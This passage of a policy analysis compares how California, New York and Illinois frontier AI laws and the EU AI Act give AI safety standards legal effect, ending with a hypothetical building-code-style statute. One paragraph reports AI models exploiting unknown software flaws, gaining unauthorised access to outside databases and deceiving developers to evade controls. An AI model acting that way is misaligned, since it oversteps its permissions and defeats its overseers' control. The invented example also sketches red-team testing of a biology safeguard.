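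A company must follow its framework once it has published one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. An outside standard can therefore become binding on a developer that promises in its framework to follow it. Like a state adopting a building code, the company chooses the standard and the edition, and decides which parts to leave out.

A developer can also change its own framework easily. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, whereas a city would normally have to propose and vote on a change before dropping a fire rule.

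This arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to run a particular test every month breaks the law if it misses one, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promises only "appropriate testing." Public criticism of weak frameworks may discourage vagueness. The fine alone is unlikely to make companies careful, since the largest possible penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

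New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same ten subjects but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. That wording should make it a little easier to reject a vague framework. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version. It required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency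 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). A detailed outside standard could have answered her objection, if a suitable one had existed.

New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to adopt rules to implement the Act, and the Act specifically mentions extra reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably make developers state which standards and editions they follow. If it ordered all developers to follow one standard, they would have a good argument that it had exceeded its powers.

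### Outside audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same words about standards as California's law. It adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

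The Act refers to outside standards here too. Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. It does not name a standard for auditing AI safety, so two auditors could use quite different methods and both claim to comply. (Who is qualified to audit comes up later.)

The audits test companies against "their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Khan found the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Still, the audits make a promise to follow an outside standard more meaningful, because if a developer's framework commits it to ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor will have to check each year whether it kept that commitment.

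Requirements for such audits are hard to get through a legislature. California added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and New York dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

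### Early evidence from California

So far, California's law has produced little public evidence about whether it makes AI safer. The state's first report on safety incidents is not due until 2027, and it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The attorney general must also start reporting on whistleblower complaints that year.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), reviews the choices California faces in carrying out the law. A year after the law passed, the state still had to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Of these choices, the level of detail matters most for outside standards, because the reference to standards will have almost no effect if the state accepts a sentence saying that a company "considers relevant standards".

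The incident reports may also be less informative than they seem. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a database without hurting anyone might never appear in the state's figures, so a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

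The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards, and criticises SB 53 for being hard to update. California's Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, partly to keep them in line with "widely accepted national and international standards", but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

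Both arguments have some merit. The state needs information before it can write good rules, and disclosure is an easy way to get it. But if the disclosures reveal a dangerous practice, SB 53 does not authorize any California agency to adopt a standard forbidding it, so the legislature would have to pass another law.

### Choosing a federal standard instead

All three frontier laws let developers comply with a federal text in place of some state requirements. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions. A developer can then declare that it will follow that text, and the state treats the developer as compliant as long as it does. A developer that has made this declaration breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal text.

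| State | Who designates the federal text | Duties it can replace | State's usual deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services may do so by regulation | Incident reporting | 15 days |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services may do so by regulation | Incident reporting, but the state still gets copies | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency must do so on its website | All duties under the Act, as far as the developer meets the federal text | 72 hours |

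Illinois lets a federal text replace more of its law than California and New York do, so it also sets stricter requirements for the text. The text must be substantially equivalent to the state's own law on incident reporting, independent audits and the reduction of catastrophic risk. California and New York require equivalence only for incident reporting, although the text must also be intended to deal with catastrophic risk.

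The same federal rule might qualify in one state but not in another. For example, a federal rule giving developers ten days to report an incident would be stricter than California's but much looser than the other two.

These clauses are the closest the frontier laws come to adoption by reference, because a public agency names a specific outside text and companies can face penalties for departing from it. They can even give legal force to voluntary federal guidance. A developer that chose to follow a designated guidance document could not ignore parts of it unless it revoked that choice and returned to the state's rules.

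These state laws also allow for changes to the federal text. California and New York must revoke a designation if the text no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois must update its guidance. Courts in Arizona and Oklahoma have rejected state laws that depended on future federal decisions. But these clauses seem safer from legal challenge because the developer chooses the federal text and a state agency has to keep checking it.

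There may be little to designate for now, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that the clauses could also help the state laws survive if Congress passes one, by reducing conflict between state and federal law.

### Standards as evidence in court

A standard can affect a company even if no government has adopted it. If someone sues over an injury, the court may use the standard to help decide whether the company took reasonable care.

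Under California's law, a developer that has followed its published framework can still face an ordinary lawsuit, because the law's duties are "cumulative with any other duties" and do not limit existing legal remedies. New York's law has a similar clause. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private individuals sue under its frontier law, according to Wilson Sonsini. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. An injured person would therefore usually have to rely on general rules about negligence or defective products.

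In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to meet it. In a 2000 case against a school district, a South Carolina appeals court held that industry standards are "often highly probative" of what care requires. A federal court in Florida similarly said in a 2012 case against the cruise company Royal Caribbean that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

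Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It is not yet settled whether AI systems count as products for this purpose, though people suing chatbot companies argue that they do. Most states let courts consider industry standards when deciding whether a design was defective or a warning was adequate, but a minority do not.

Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, but it does not guarantee protection. The Future of Privacy Forum lists exceptions from cases against General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and the tyre maker Uniroyal Goodrich. The exceptions involved manufacturers that met industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money, failed to warn about a risk they knew remained, or knowingly endangered people.

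The forum argues that courts already use texts such as NIST's framework to define reasonable care. The negligence cases it cites, however, concern a school district and a cruise line. They are good evidence that courts would probably use an AI standard this way, but they do not show that any court has. The forum's claim that following NIST's or ISO's standards could decide most strict liability cases also seems too strong, given how many exceptions the forum lists for punitive damages alone.

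One advantage of using standards as evidence, rather than adopting them into law, is that an injured person's lawyer can cite the newest edition as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a legislature. A developer that knew about a new test and ignored it might struggle to convince a jury that it was careful, even if every law still cited the old edition.

The disadvantages are serious, though. The standard is only evidence, so two juries could hear about the same test and disagree about whether a careful company would have run it. A builder cannot escape an adopted code by arguing that a reasonable person would have ignored it. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, which may be tolerable for a faulty chatbot but is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, especially one whose damages the developer could not pay.

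### What these laws leave out

Unlike Oklahoma's building rule, the three frontier laws do not name a standard, so each developer decides which standard and edition to use and whether to modify it. Two competitors in California could cite different standards, or different versions of the same one, and the state would have no common text to compare them against.

Laws that do name a text, such as Texas's, also accept other "recognized" frameworks, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that most of the bills do not specify which standards would qualify. Suppose one company earns a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, while another follows a short checklist from a trade association with members in twenty countries. Both could claim to follow an internationally recognised framework. The second company might discover that its checklist did not qualify only when it tried to use the defence in court.

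These laws also do not require an official to approve a model before release, the way a building department approves a new building before anyone may occupy it. In California, a developer may publish its transparency report on the same day it deploys the model. New York's law comes slightly closer to a permit, since a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement only has to cover the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, so a developer could complete it accurately without having tested the model.

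## How does the European Union give private standards legal effect?

The European Union (EU) officially reviews private standards before giving them legal effect, a step most of the American laws lack. Under its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member country, a company gets legal credit for following a standard only after a public body has requested the standard, reviewed it and cited a particular edition. Companies do not have to follow these standards, and by late 2026 only one standard was ready.

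### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have written general "essential requirements" for a type of product and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained this approach in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The AI Act uses the same method for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts. Most duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system. The Act requires, for example, that people can oversee a high-risk system and that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. It leaves the methods for testing these requirements to the standards.

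The Commission asked two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A joint committee, JTC 21, has handled CEN and CENELEC's AI work since June 2021.

So far, only EN 18286, a standard on quality management, has been through the whole process. JTC 21's draft went to the national members for comment on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, but it had no legal effect yet. The Commission first had to decide whether the text met its request and gave people the protection that the Act requires. It then cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, with effect from 14 October. The July and October dates come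 from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The EU calls a standard written at the Commission's request a "harmonised standard".

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), a system that follows a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement in question. Washington's HB 2157 would create a similar presumption for companies that follow NIST's framework, but it would not require an official to check first that the framework fits the state's law.

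The Commission also monitors the drafting through seven officials who attend JTC 21 as observers and can advise but not vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member country can formally object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How this differs from adopting a building code

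| | Building code in Oklahoma | Harmonised standard under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to follow the text? | Yes, with the state's amendments | No |
| Who can change the requirements? | The state, and local governments with its approval | Only the standards bodies |
| What if a company prefers another method? | It needs an official to accept the method as equivalent | It has to show that it meets the Act some other way |
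| What happens when a new edition comes out? | Nothing, until the state adopts it | Nothing, until the Commission cites it |

A European provider that ignores EN 18286 still needs a quality management system, because Article 17 of the Act requires one. It has to work out for itself how to comply with the article and be ready to defend its interpretation. A large company with its own lawyers may be willing to do this, but a small one will probably buy the standard and follow it.

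Harmonised standards are optional, but a provider that doesn't apply them sometimes has to hire an independent assessor. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess the system itself only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or their official substitute.

Member countries cannot amend a harmonised standard. CEN's rules require its national members to publish each European standard unchanged, so every national version of EN 18286 contains the same requirements. A provider can therefore design a system once and sell it in all 27 EU countries. But a country that finds the standard too weak cannot tighten it the way a Californian city can tighten a building code for local reasons. It can only object, and the Commission decides whether to accept the objection.

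The European Commission has less power over a standard's text than Oklahoma's building commission, which can delete a clause and write a stricter one. The European Commission can refuse or limit a citation, but by its own account it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". If a standard on accuracy left out an important test, the Commission could send it back but could not add the test itself.

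### The official substitute

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under certain conditions, the first of which appear in Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024). The Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. There must also be no prospect of a suitable citation within a reasonable time.

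Common specifications create the same presumption as a harmonised standard but put more pressure on companies to comply, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own method as at least equivalent, much as a builder must under the IBC's equivalency clause.

Common specifications are the EU's fallback when standards bodies are slow or uncooperative, but they were not ready either when CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act lists them among the things that were late. A state that wants a similar fallback would need to pay for staff who can write technical rules at short notice, and would have to start before it knew whether the private body would fail.

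### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of high-risk systems were due to start complying in August 2026. If that date had stood, they would have had to meet the Act's general requirements without any cited standards to follow.

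The EU postponed the duties instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to member countries' delays in setting up their enforcement authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
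|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

These dates are fixed. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the new dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties could again start before the standards are ready. As of October 2026, all the harmonised standards except EN 18286 were still in development. The Omnibus also tells the Commission to request more harmonised standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and other safety laws.

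The postponement may have a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. A system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, and the provider can keep selling the same model as long as its design does not change significantly. Building codes treat existing houses similarly. A provider whose product might not meet the duties therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027, although AI systems change so often that many will probably lose the exemption.

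CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, which is a management standard. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), it covers matters such as data management, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and it explains how it relates to ISO/IEC 42001. It should help a provider satisfy Article 17. But a company that sells software for screening job applicants could follow it closely and still not know how accurate the software has to be, because a different standard covers accuracy. The first AI standard to gain legal effect in Europe therefore has the same limitation as the texts available to an American state.

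A legislature could avoid part of Europe's trouble by waiting until a standard exists before setting a date for compliance. States do this with building codes as a matter of course, since they can only adopt an edition that someone has already finished. (How well either method can keep up with AI is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards in progress cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. Article 40 would allow harmonised standards for those models too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission relies on a code of practice under Article 56 instead.

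Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

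The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Like California's law, it has each developer write a safety framework, but it is more specific about some of the contents. One measure requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Others require a "healthy risk culture" and enough staff, money and computing power for the people in these roles.

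An outsider could easily check whether a company had filled the four roles, but whether it has a healthy culture is much harder to verify. Even the roles need explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) devotes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist mostly to the measure on roles, because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

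A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but only harmonised standards and common specifications provide a presumption of conformity. The Commission used to have the power to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine it for violations since August 2026. Signing mostly makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. For the models that most worry safety researchers, Europe therefore relies on a text with less legal force than a harmonised standard and much less than an adopted building code.

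### Standards as part of EU law

One of the two main court rulings on harmonised standards came from a construction dispute. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral in the stone that can swell. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and Ireland's supreme court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

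The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, because following the standard has legal consequences even though compliance is voluntary. The Court gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and deciding on publication. This resembles the American reasoning that a private body may help to write rules if a public agency keeps the final say.

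Under the ruling, the presumption of conformity also did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was fit for sale under contract law. By the same logic, a provider that followed a cited AI standard could probably still lose if a customer sued.

People have a strong claim to read standards that are part of the law. In 2018, the American group Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to find out what the law expects of them.

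The judges did not decide whether a harmonised standard can have copyright. The case was about a request for documents held by the Commission, so standards bodies could keep selling their texts. DIN (2026) lists the German version of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) named the ruling as one of several threats to the AI standards, along with disputes over how closely they should match international ones. These two threats are connected because ISO also sells its standards and has less reason to let European bodies reuse them if the public can then get the text for free.

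Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has tried to extend the two rulings. It argued in a complaint to the Ombudsman that if harmonised standards are law, the public should know who drafts them. When the group asked for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them.

The Ombudsman ruled on the complaint on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had done nothing improper and gives standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. This is a fairly good result for the Commission, though it is odd that the Commission was responsible for checking a legal text and could not say who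 its authors worked for.

### Do providers end up setting their own standards?

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), the law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that AI companies are already doing the work that the Act left to standards. The Act states general requirements and leaves the details to standards. If a standard is missing, the provider has to decide what the requirement means, and it records that decision in its compliance documents. If someone is harmed and the case reaches court, the judge has little else to rely on, so the provider's interpretation can become the accepted meaning of the law.

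Cofone gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud. No standard specifies how many innocent people the system may flag, or how carefully a person has to review each case. The agency or its supplier will make those choices, which will be central when a court later considers whether the system complied. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Cofone thinks a published limit on errors could have forced an earlier correction. It might have, but only if someone had measured the error rate and had the power to act on it.

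Cofone puts part of the blame on a gap between engineers, who think about how systems fail, and lawyers, who think about rights and responsibility. Few people are fluent in both. Some of the Act's requirements may also conflict. For example, the most accurate version of a system could be one that people cannot effectively oversee, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. He wants lawyers and engineers to draft such provisions together from the start.

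Since Cofone wrote, the postponement has freed providers of high-risk systems from having to certify them against missing standards, at least until December 2027. But people who apply for jobs or benefits in the meantime do not get the protection the Act promised. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between another delay and the self-made rules Cofone describes.

Most of his criticism is about the absence of standards, so it is also an argument for finishing them. A completed standard would give authorities something to compare a provider's choices with, spare small companies much legal guesswork, and give the whole EU one shared text. Because the standard is optional, a company with a better method could use that method without waiting years for a new edition. The Commission can also point to four decades of experience with other products, though these were mostly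 physical goods, which engineers know much more about testing than AI systems.

But a finished standard could still leave the important choices to providers. Cofone notes that companies in the working groups have an incentive to keep the requirements loose. If JTC 21 produced a standard under which each provider sets its own "appropriate" error rate and documents its reasons, a provider could follow it, receive the presumption of conformity and be judged by a figure it had picked. The Commission has promised to check that each standard guarantees the level of protection the Act requires, so it would have good grounds to reject this one. But it would be rejecting a text that had taken years to write, with the new deadline approaching and no common specification ready to replace it.

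## What would adopting an AI standard in the building-code manner look like?

Neither the EU nor any American state has adopted an AI safety standard the way Oklahoma adopted the IBC. The example below shows how a state could do it. The state, the code, the body that wrote it and the developer are all invented.

Suppose an industry body called the Frontier Safety Council publishes the 2027 edition of a Frontier AI Safety Code. The code covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sets out tests for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards a developer must install. It also bars a developer from releasing a model until a public official has issued a certificate, much as a new building needs a certificate of occupancy before anyone may move in. No real text is this complete, so the example assumes the council has solved some of the measurement problems that today's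 standards leave open.

The state legislature then passes an act with eight short sections.

### The edition and the changes

> Section 1. This state adopts the Frontier AI Safety Code, 2027 edition, first printing, with the changes in Sections 2 to 4. A later edition has no force here until the Commissioner adopts it by rule after public notice and a hearing.

The International Code Council (ICC) gives cities a sample ordinance that does the same job for buildings. The 2009 version, reprinted in the ICC's *Legal Aspects, Permits, and Inspections*, names one edition of the code and puts local changes in a separate section, so updates need very little drafting. A 2025 bill in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, replaced "2018" with "2021" in its clauses on existing buildings and swimming pools. Before Fort Collins, Colorado, replaced its 2021 International Building Code with the 2024 edition, the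 city clerk advertised the hearing twice in a local newspaper.

The drafter must decide how much discretion to give whoever handles updates. A model act from NCOIL (2024), an association of state legislators who work on insurance, directs a state commission to adopt the "latest editions" of the main building codes. That wording discourages delay but probably makes it hard to reject a bad edition. Section 1 lets the Commissioner reject a new edition, and it avoids the constitutional objection to letting a private body's revisions take effect automatically.

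> Section 2. Delete Section 702 of the Code (reports of incidents to the Council).

In this example, developers already have to report incidents to a state agency, so a second report to a private body would add work for little benefit. Real deletions can be just as routine. In the Washington State Building Code Council's *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment* (2024), an advisory group proposed striking an exception from the fire code because it relied on another ICC code that Washington does not use. On the state's form, the group had to give the exact wording and its reasons, and say whether the change had an economic impact. If it had, the group would also have had to estimate building costs, extra inspection time and the effects on small businesses.

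Deleting an expensive safety test would look the same in the text as deleting a duplicate report. Developers would probably propose lists of deletions, as home builders do. The drafter therefore has to decide whether anyone who wants a requirement removed must first publish a justification. Washington's form, with a question about risk added, would be a good starting point, although the answers to that question would often be guesses.

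> Section 3. In Section 512.1 of the Code, replace "ten working days" with "twenty working days".

Section 512.1 sets how long outside testers must have access to a model before its release. A state could change that period when it adopts the standard, just as building departments routinely amend model codes. Some amendments come with explanations. The North Central Texas Council of Governments, for example, prints a reason after its amendments to the 2024 IBC (NCTCOG). A California city that wants a stricter building rule has to show that local climate, geology or topography justifies it. Those conditions don't apply to AI, so the drafter must either allow any stricter rule or invent another test of reasonableness.

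The drafter also has to choose what to tighten. A twenty-day limit is easy to check. A stricter limit on how dangerous a model may be would matter more, but it would depend on measurements that experts still dispute.

> Section 4. Appendix C (models used only inside the developer's company) is part of this law. The other appendices are not.

The ICC's sample ordinance has a blank where a city lists the appendices it wants. A standards body can use an appendix for rules that its members could not agree to impose on everyone, and the legislature then has to decide whether the rule is ready. A rule on developers' internal use of their own models could go in an appendix, and there is a good case for it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for federal rules to cover internal use because a model can reach dangerous capabilities before the public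 has access to it. Enforcement would be harder, though, since an inspector might not know that an internal model exists.

### Alternatives and emergencies

> Section 5. The Commissioner may accept a safeguard or test that differs from the Code's if the developer proves in writing that it is at least as effective and as durable. The Commissioner must give written reasons for refusing. Until the Commissioner accepts the alternative, the developer must follow the Code.

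This is the equivalency clause. Under the 2024 IBC's version, officials compare up to six qualities, including effectiveness and durability, according to Thomas's training course, *2024 IBC Update*. Such clauses can accommodate large changes in how people build. For example, officials approved shopping malls as alternative designs until 1982, according to Thornburg (2024).

The drafter has to choose which qualities to compare. Engineers know what strength means for a beam, but there is no settled list of qualities for AI safeguards. Section 5 borrows "effective" and "durable" from the IBC. An effective safeguard would stop dangerous uses, and a durable one would keep stopping them as people look for ways around it.

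> Section 6. If the Commissioner finds an immediate danger to life that the Code does not address, the Commissioner may add a requirement by written order. The order lapses after 90 days unless the Commissioner adopts it by ordinary rule.

Oklahoma's building commission used a similar power in 2020. Emergency rules for buildings can also loosen requirements. For example, a proposal from an International Code Council (2023) committee dealt with special allowances officials could make during a disaster. But an AI emergency would more often call for an extra test or safeguard.

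A state would have to decide how long one official may act alone. ARI would let senior federal officials halt development of a model or recall it, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A limit that short makes sense for an order that shuts down a company's main product. Ninety days is more suitable for a new test that applies to every developer, because the Commissioner needs time to write a permanent rule. A state that wanted both powers should give them separate limits.

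### Access and enforcement

> Section 7. This act takes effect only after the Council has licensed the state to publish the adopted text online, free for anyone to read, download and print.

The International Code Council's (ICC) 2009 sample ordinance relied on three paper copies in a government office for public access. The ICC's codes are now free to view online, but it still restricts their use. According to the preface to its *2024 International Building Code* (2023), a government may print its own amendments but not the code itself. A recent ICC *Sample Adoption Ordinance*, for existing buildings, has the city acknowledge the ICC's copyright.

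A drafter can accept terms like these or ask for better ones. Section 7 makes the licence a condition of adoption because the state has the most bargaining power before it adopts the text. A council funded by AI companies would have little reason to refuse.

> Section 8. The Commissioner for AI Safety enforces the Code. The Commissioner may inspect records, test models, refuse certificates and make a developer pay for an independent technical opinion. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

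The IBC leaves a blank for the name of the department and gives its head, the building official, power to interpret the code but not to waive its specific requirements. The drafter could give the equivalent role for AI to an existing agency, which would be quicker, or to a new one, which might attract better specialists. Either would need a budget large enough to compete with AI companies for staff.

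The ICC's current sample for the IBC also provides that if a court strikes down one clause, the rest stay in force (International Code Council). An AI act would need this protection more than most building ordinances do, because developers would have the money and a reason to challenge it.

### A safeguard the code does not mention

Suppose Section 410 of the invented code requires every model to have a filter, a separate program that reads the model's answers and blocks any that would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer wants to release a model without a filter because filters are slow and often block legitimate scientists. Instead, the developer has removed dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learned it. The code does not mention this method.

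The developer needs permission under Section 5 only because it wants to replace the filter with another safeguard. The code sets a minimum, so the developer could keep the filter and add the other safeguard without permission.

The Commissioner decides, but the developer has to supply the proof, so it hires a laboratory. The laboratory tries 10,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of each version of the model. It succeeds 12 times on the version with the filter and 9 times on the version with the cleaned data, so the new method seems slightly more effective.

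The Commissioner's staff then ask the laboratory to repeat the attempts after uploading published biology papers to the model. The filtered version now fails 15 times and the other version fails 140 times, because the model can learn from the papers what the developer removed from its training data. Users would probably discover this trick soon after release, so the new safeguard is less durable than the filter.

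Two rules in the IBC would help stop a developer from choosing the one test that its safeguard passes. The first is that tests must be on a large enough scale to predict how the product will perform in use. For an AI model, this would mean testing it with the uploads, web search and other tools that customers will have. The second is that if there is no recognised test standard, the building official approves the procedure, and someone acceptable to the official carries it out.

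On this evidence, the Commissioner should refuse and explain why. The refusal would inconvenience the developer but not ban the model, since the developer can still install the filter and get its certificate. It could also reapply with a compromise, such as using the filter only in conversations where someone has uploaded a document.

If the Commissioner had accepted the new method, the approval would have covered only this model. Building officials keep written records of such decisions, which can help later applicants. An AI regulator would have to be more careful about publishing its records, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails is also useful to an attacker.

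### If the official cannot judge

A Commissioner without expert staff might not have thought to upload the papers. The first result, 9 failures against 12, would then have looked like a good reason to approve.

A building official who lacks the necessary expertise can require a report from a qualified engineer or laboratory at the owner's expense, and can also ask for a peer review. Sometimes an outside organisation has already done much of the evaluation. ICC-ES, the ICC's product evaluation service, writes "acceptance criteria" for products that the codes do not directly cover. A committee of code officials considers these criteria in public meetings three times a year, according to ICC-ES's *Evaluation Committee*. ICC-ES also reviews test data that building departments send in, a programme it resumed in 2018 because of demand (ACHR News' *ICC-ES Resumes Its Building Department Service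 Due to Demand* (2018)).

An AI regulator would have much less help. ARI says there is no healthy market for independent AI verifiers and wants the government to do all the checking at first. The work can also be expensive. METR's investigation of a single attack involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to an article excerpted in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Section 8 would let the state bill the developer, but the state would still have to find a competent, independent reviewer.

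The Appia Foundation may provide the closest equivalent to ICC-ES. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. If those criteria covered new safeguards, each state would not have to design its own tests.

The act also has to specify what happens if nobody suitable is available. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would favour the developer when the state knew least about the safeguard. ARI's rule would instead halt development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. Section 5 is milder because the developer can release the model as long as it uses the filter.

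This works only while the filter is effective. If attackers had learned to defeat it, the developer could comply with the code by installing a filter that everyone knew was useless. The Commissioner would then need the emergency power in Section 6, and enough expertise to know what to require instead.

### Which provisions would transfer

| Provision | Would it transfer easily? | Why |
|---|---|---|
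| Dated edition, with a hearing before each update | Yes | It needs only a finished text and ordinary public procedure |
| Printed deletions and stricter rules | Yes, as drafting | The state can list its changes, but has little evidence of how they affect safety |
| Optional appendix | Yes | The legislature can adopt or omit it by name |
| Equivalency clause | Not yet | It assumes agreed tests and people who can interpret them |
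| Emergency power | Partly | The order is easy to write, but the official has to recognise the danger in time |
| Free public access | Yes | The state can require a licence, though some test questions must stay secret |
| Named official | Partly | A state can create the post more easily than a trained inspectorate |

### Earlier proposals

The computer scientist Carl Landwehr proposed something similar for ordinary software in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code* (Communications of the ACM, 2015). He compared cybersecurity workers to firefighters in a medieval town where builders keep putting up firetraps. Under his plan, experts and software companies would agree on a code, perhaps with support from insurers, and governments could adopt and adapt it later.

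Landwehr wanted inspections to be simple. Many attacks exploit basic programming mistakes, such as the missing memory check behind the Heartbleed flaw, which went unnoticed for more than two years. Automated tools can find whole classes of such mistakes, so his code would require evidence that software for self-driving cars or industrial controls was free of them. It would leave out requirements that need intensive expert review, because there would be too few qualified reviewers.

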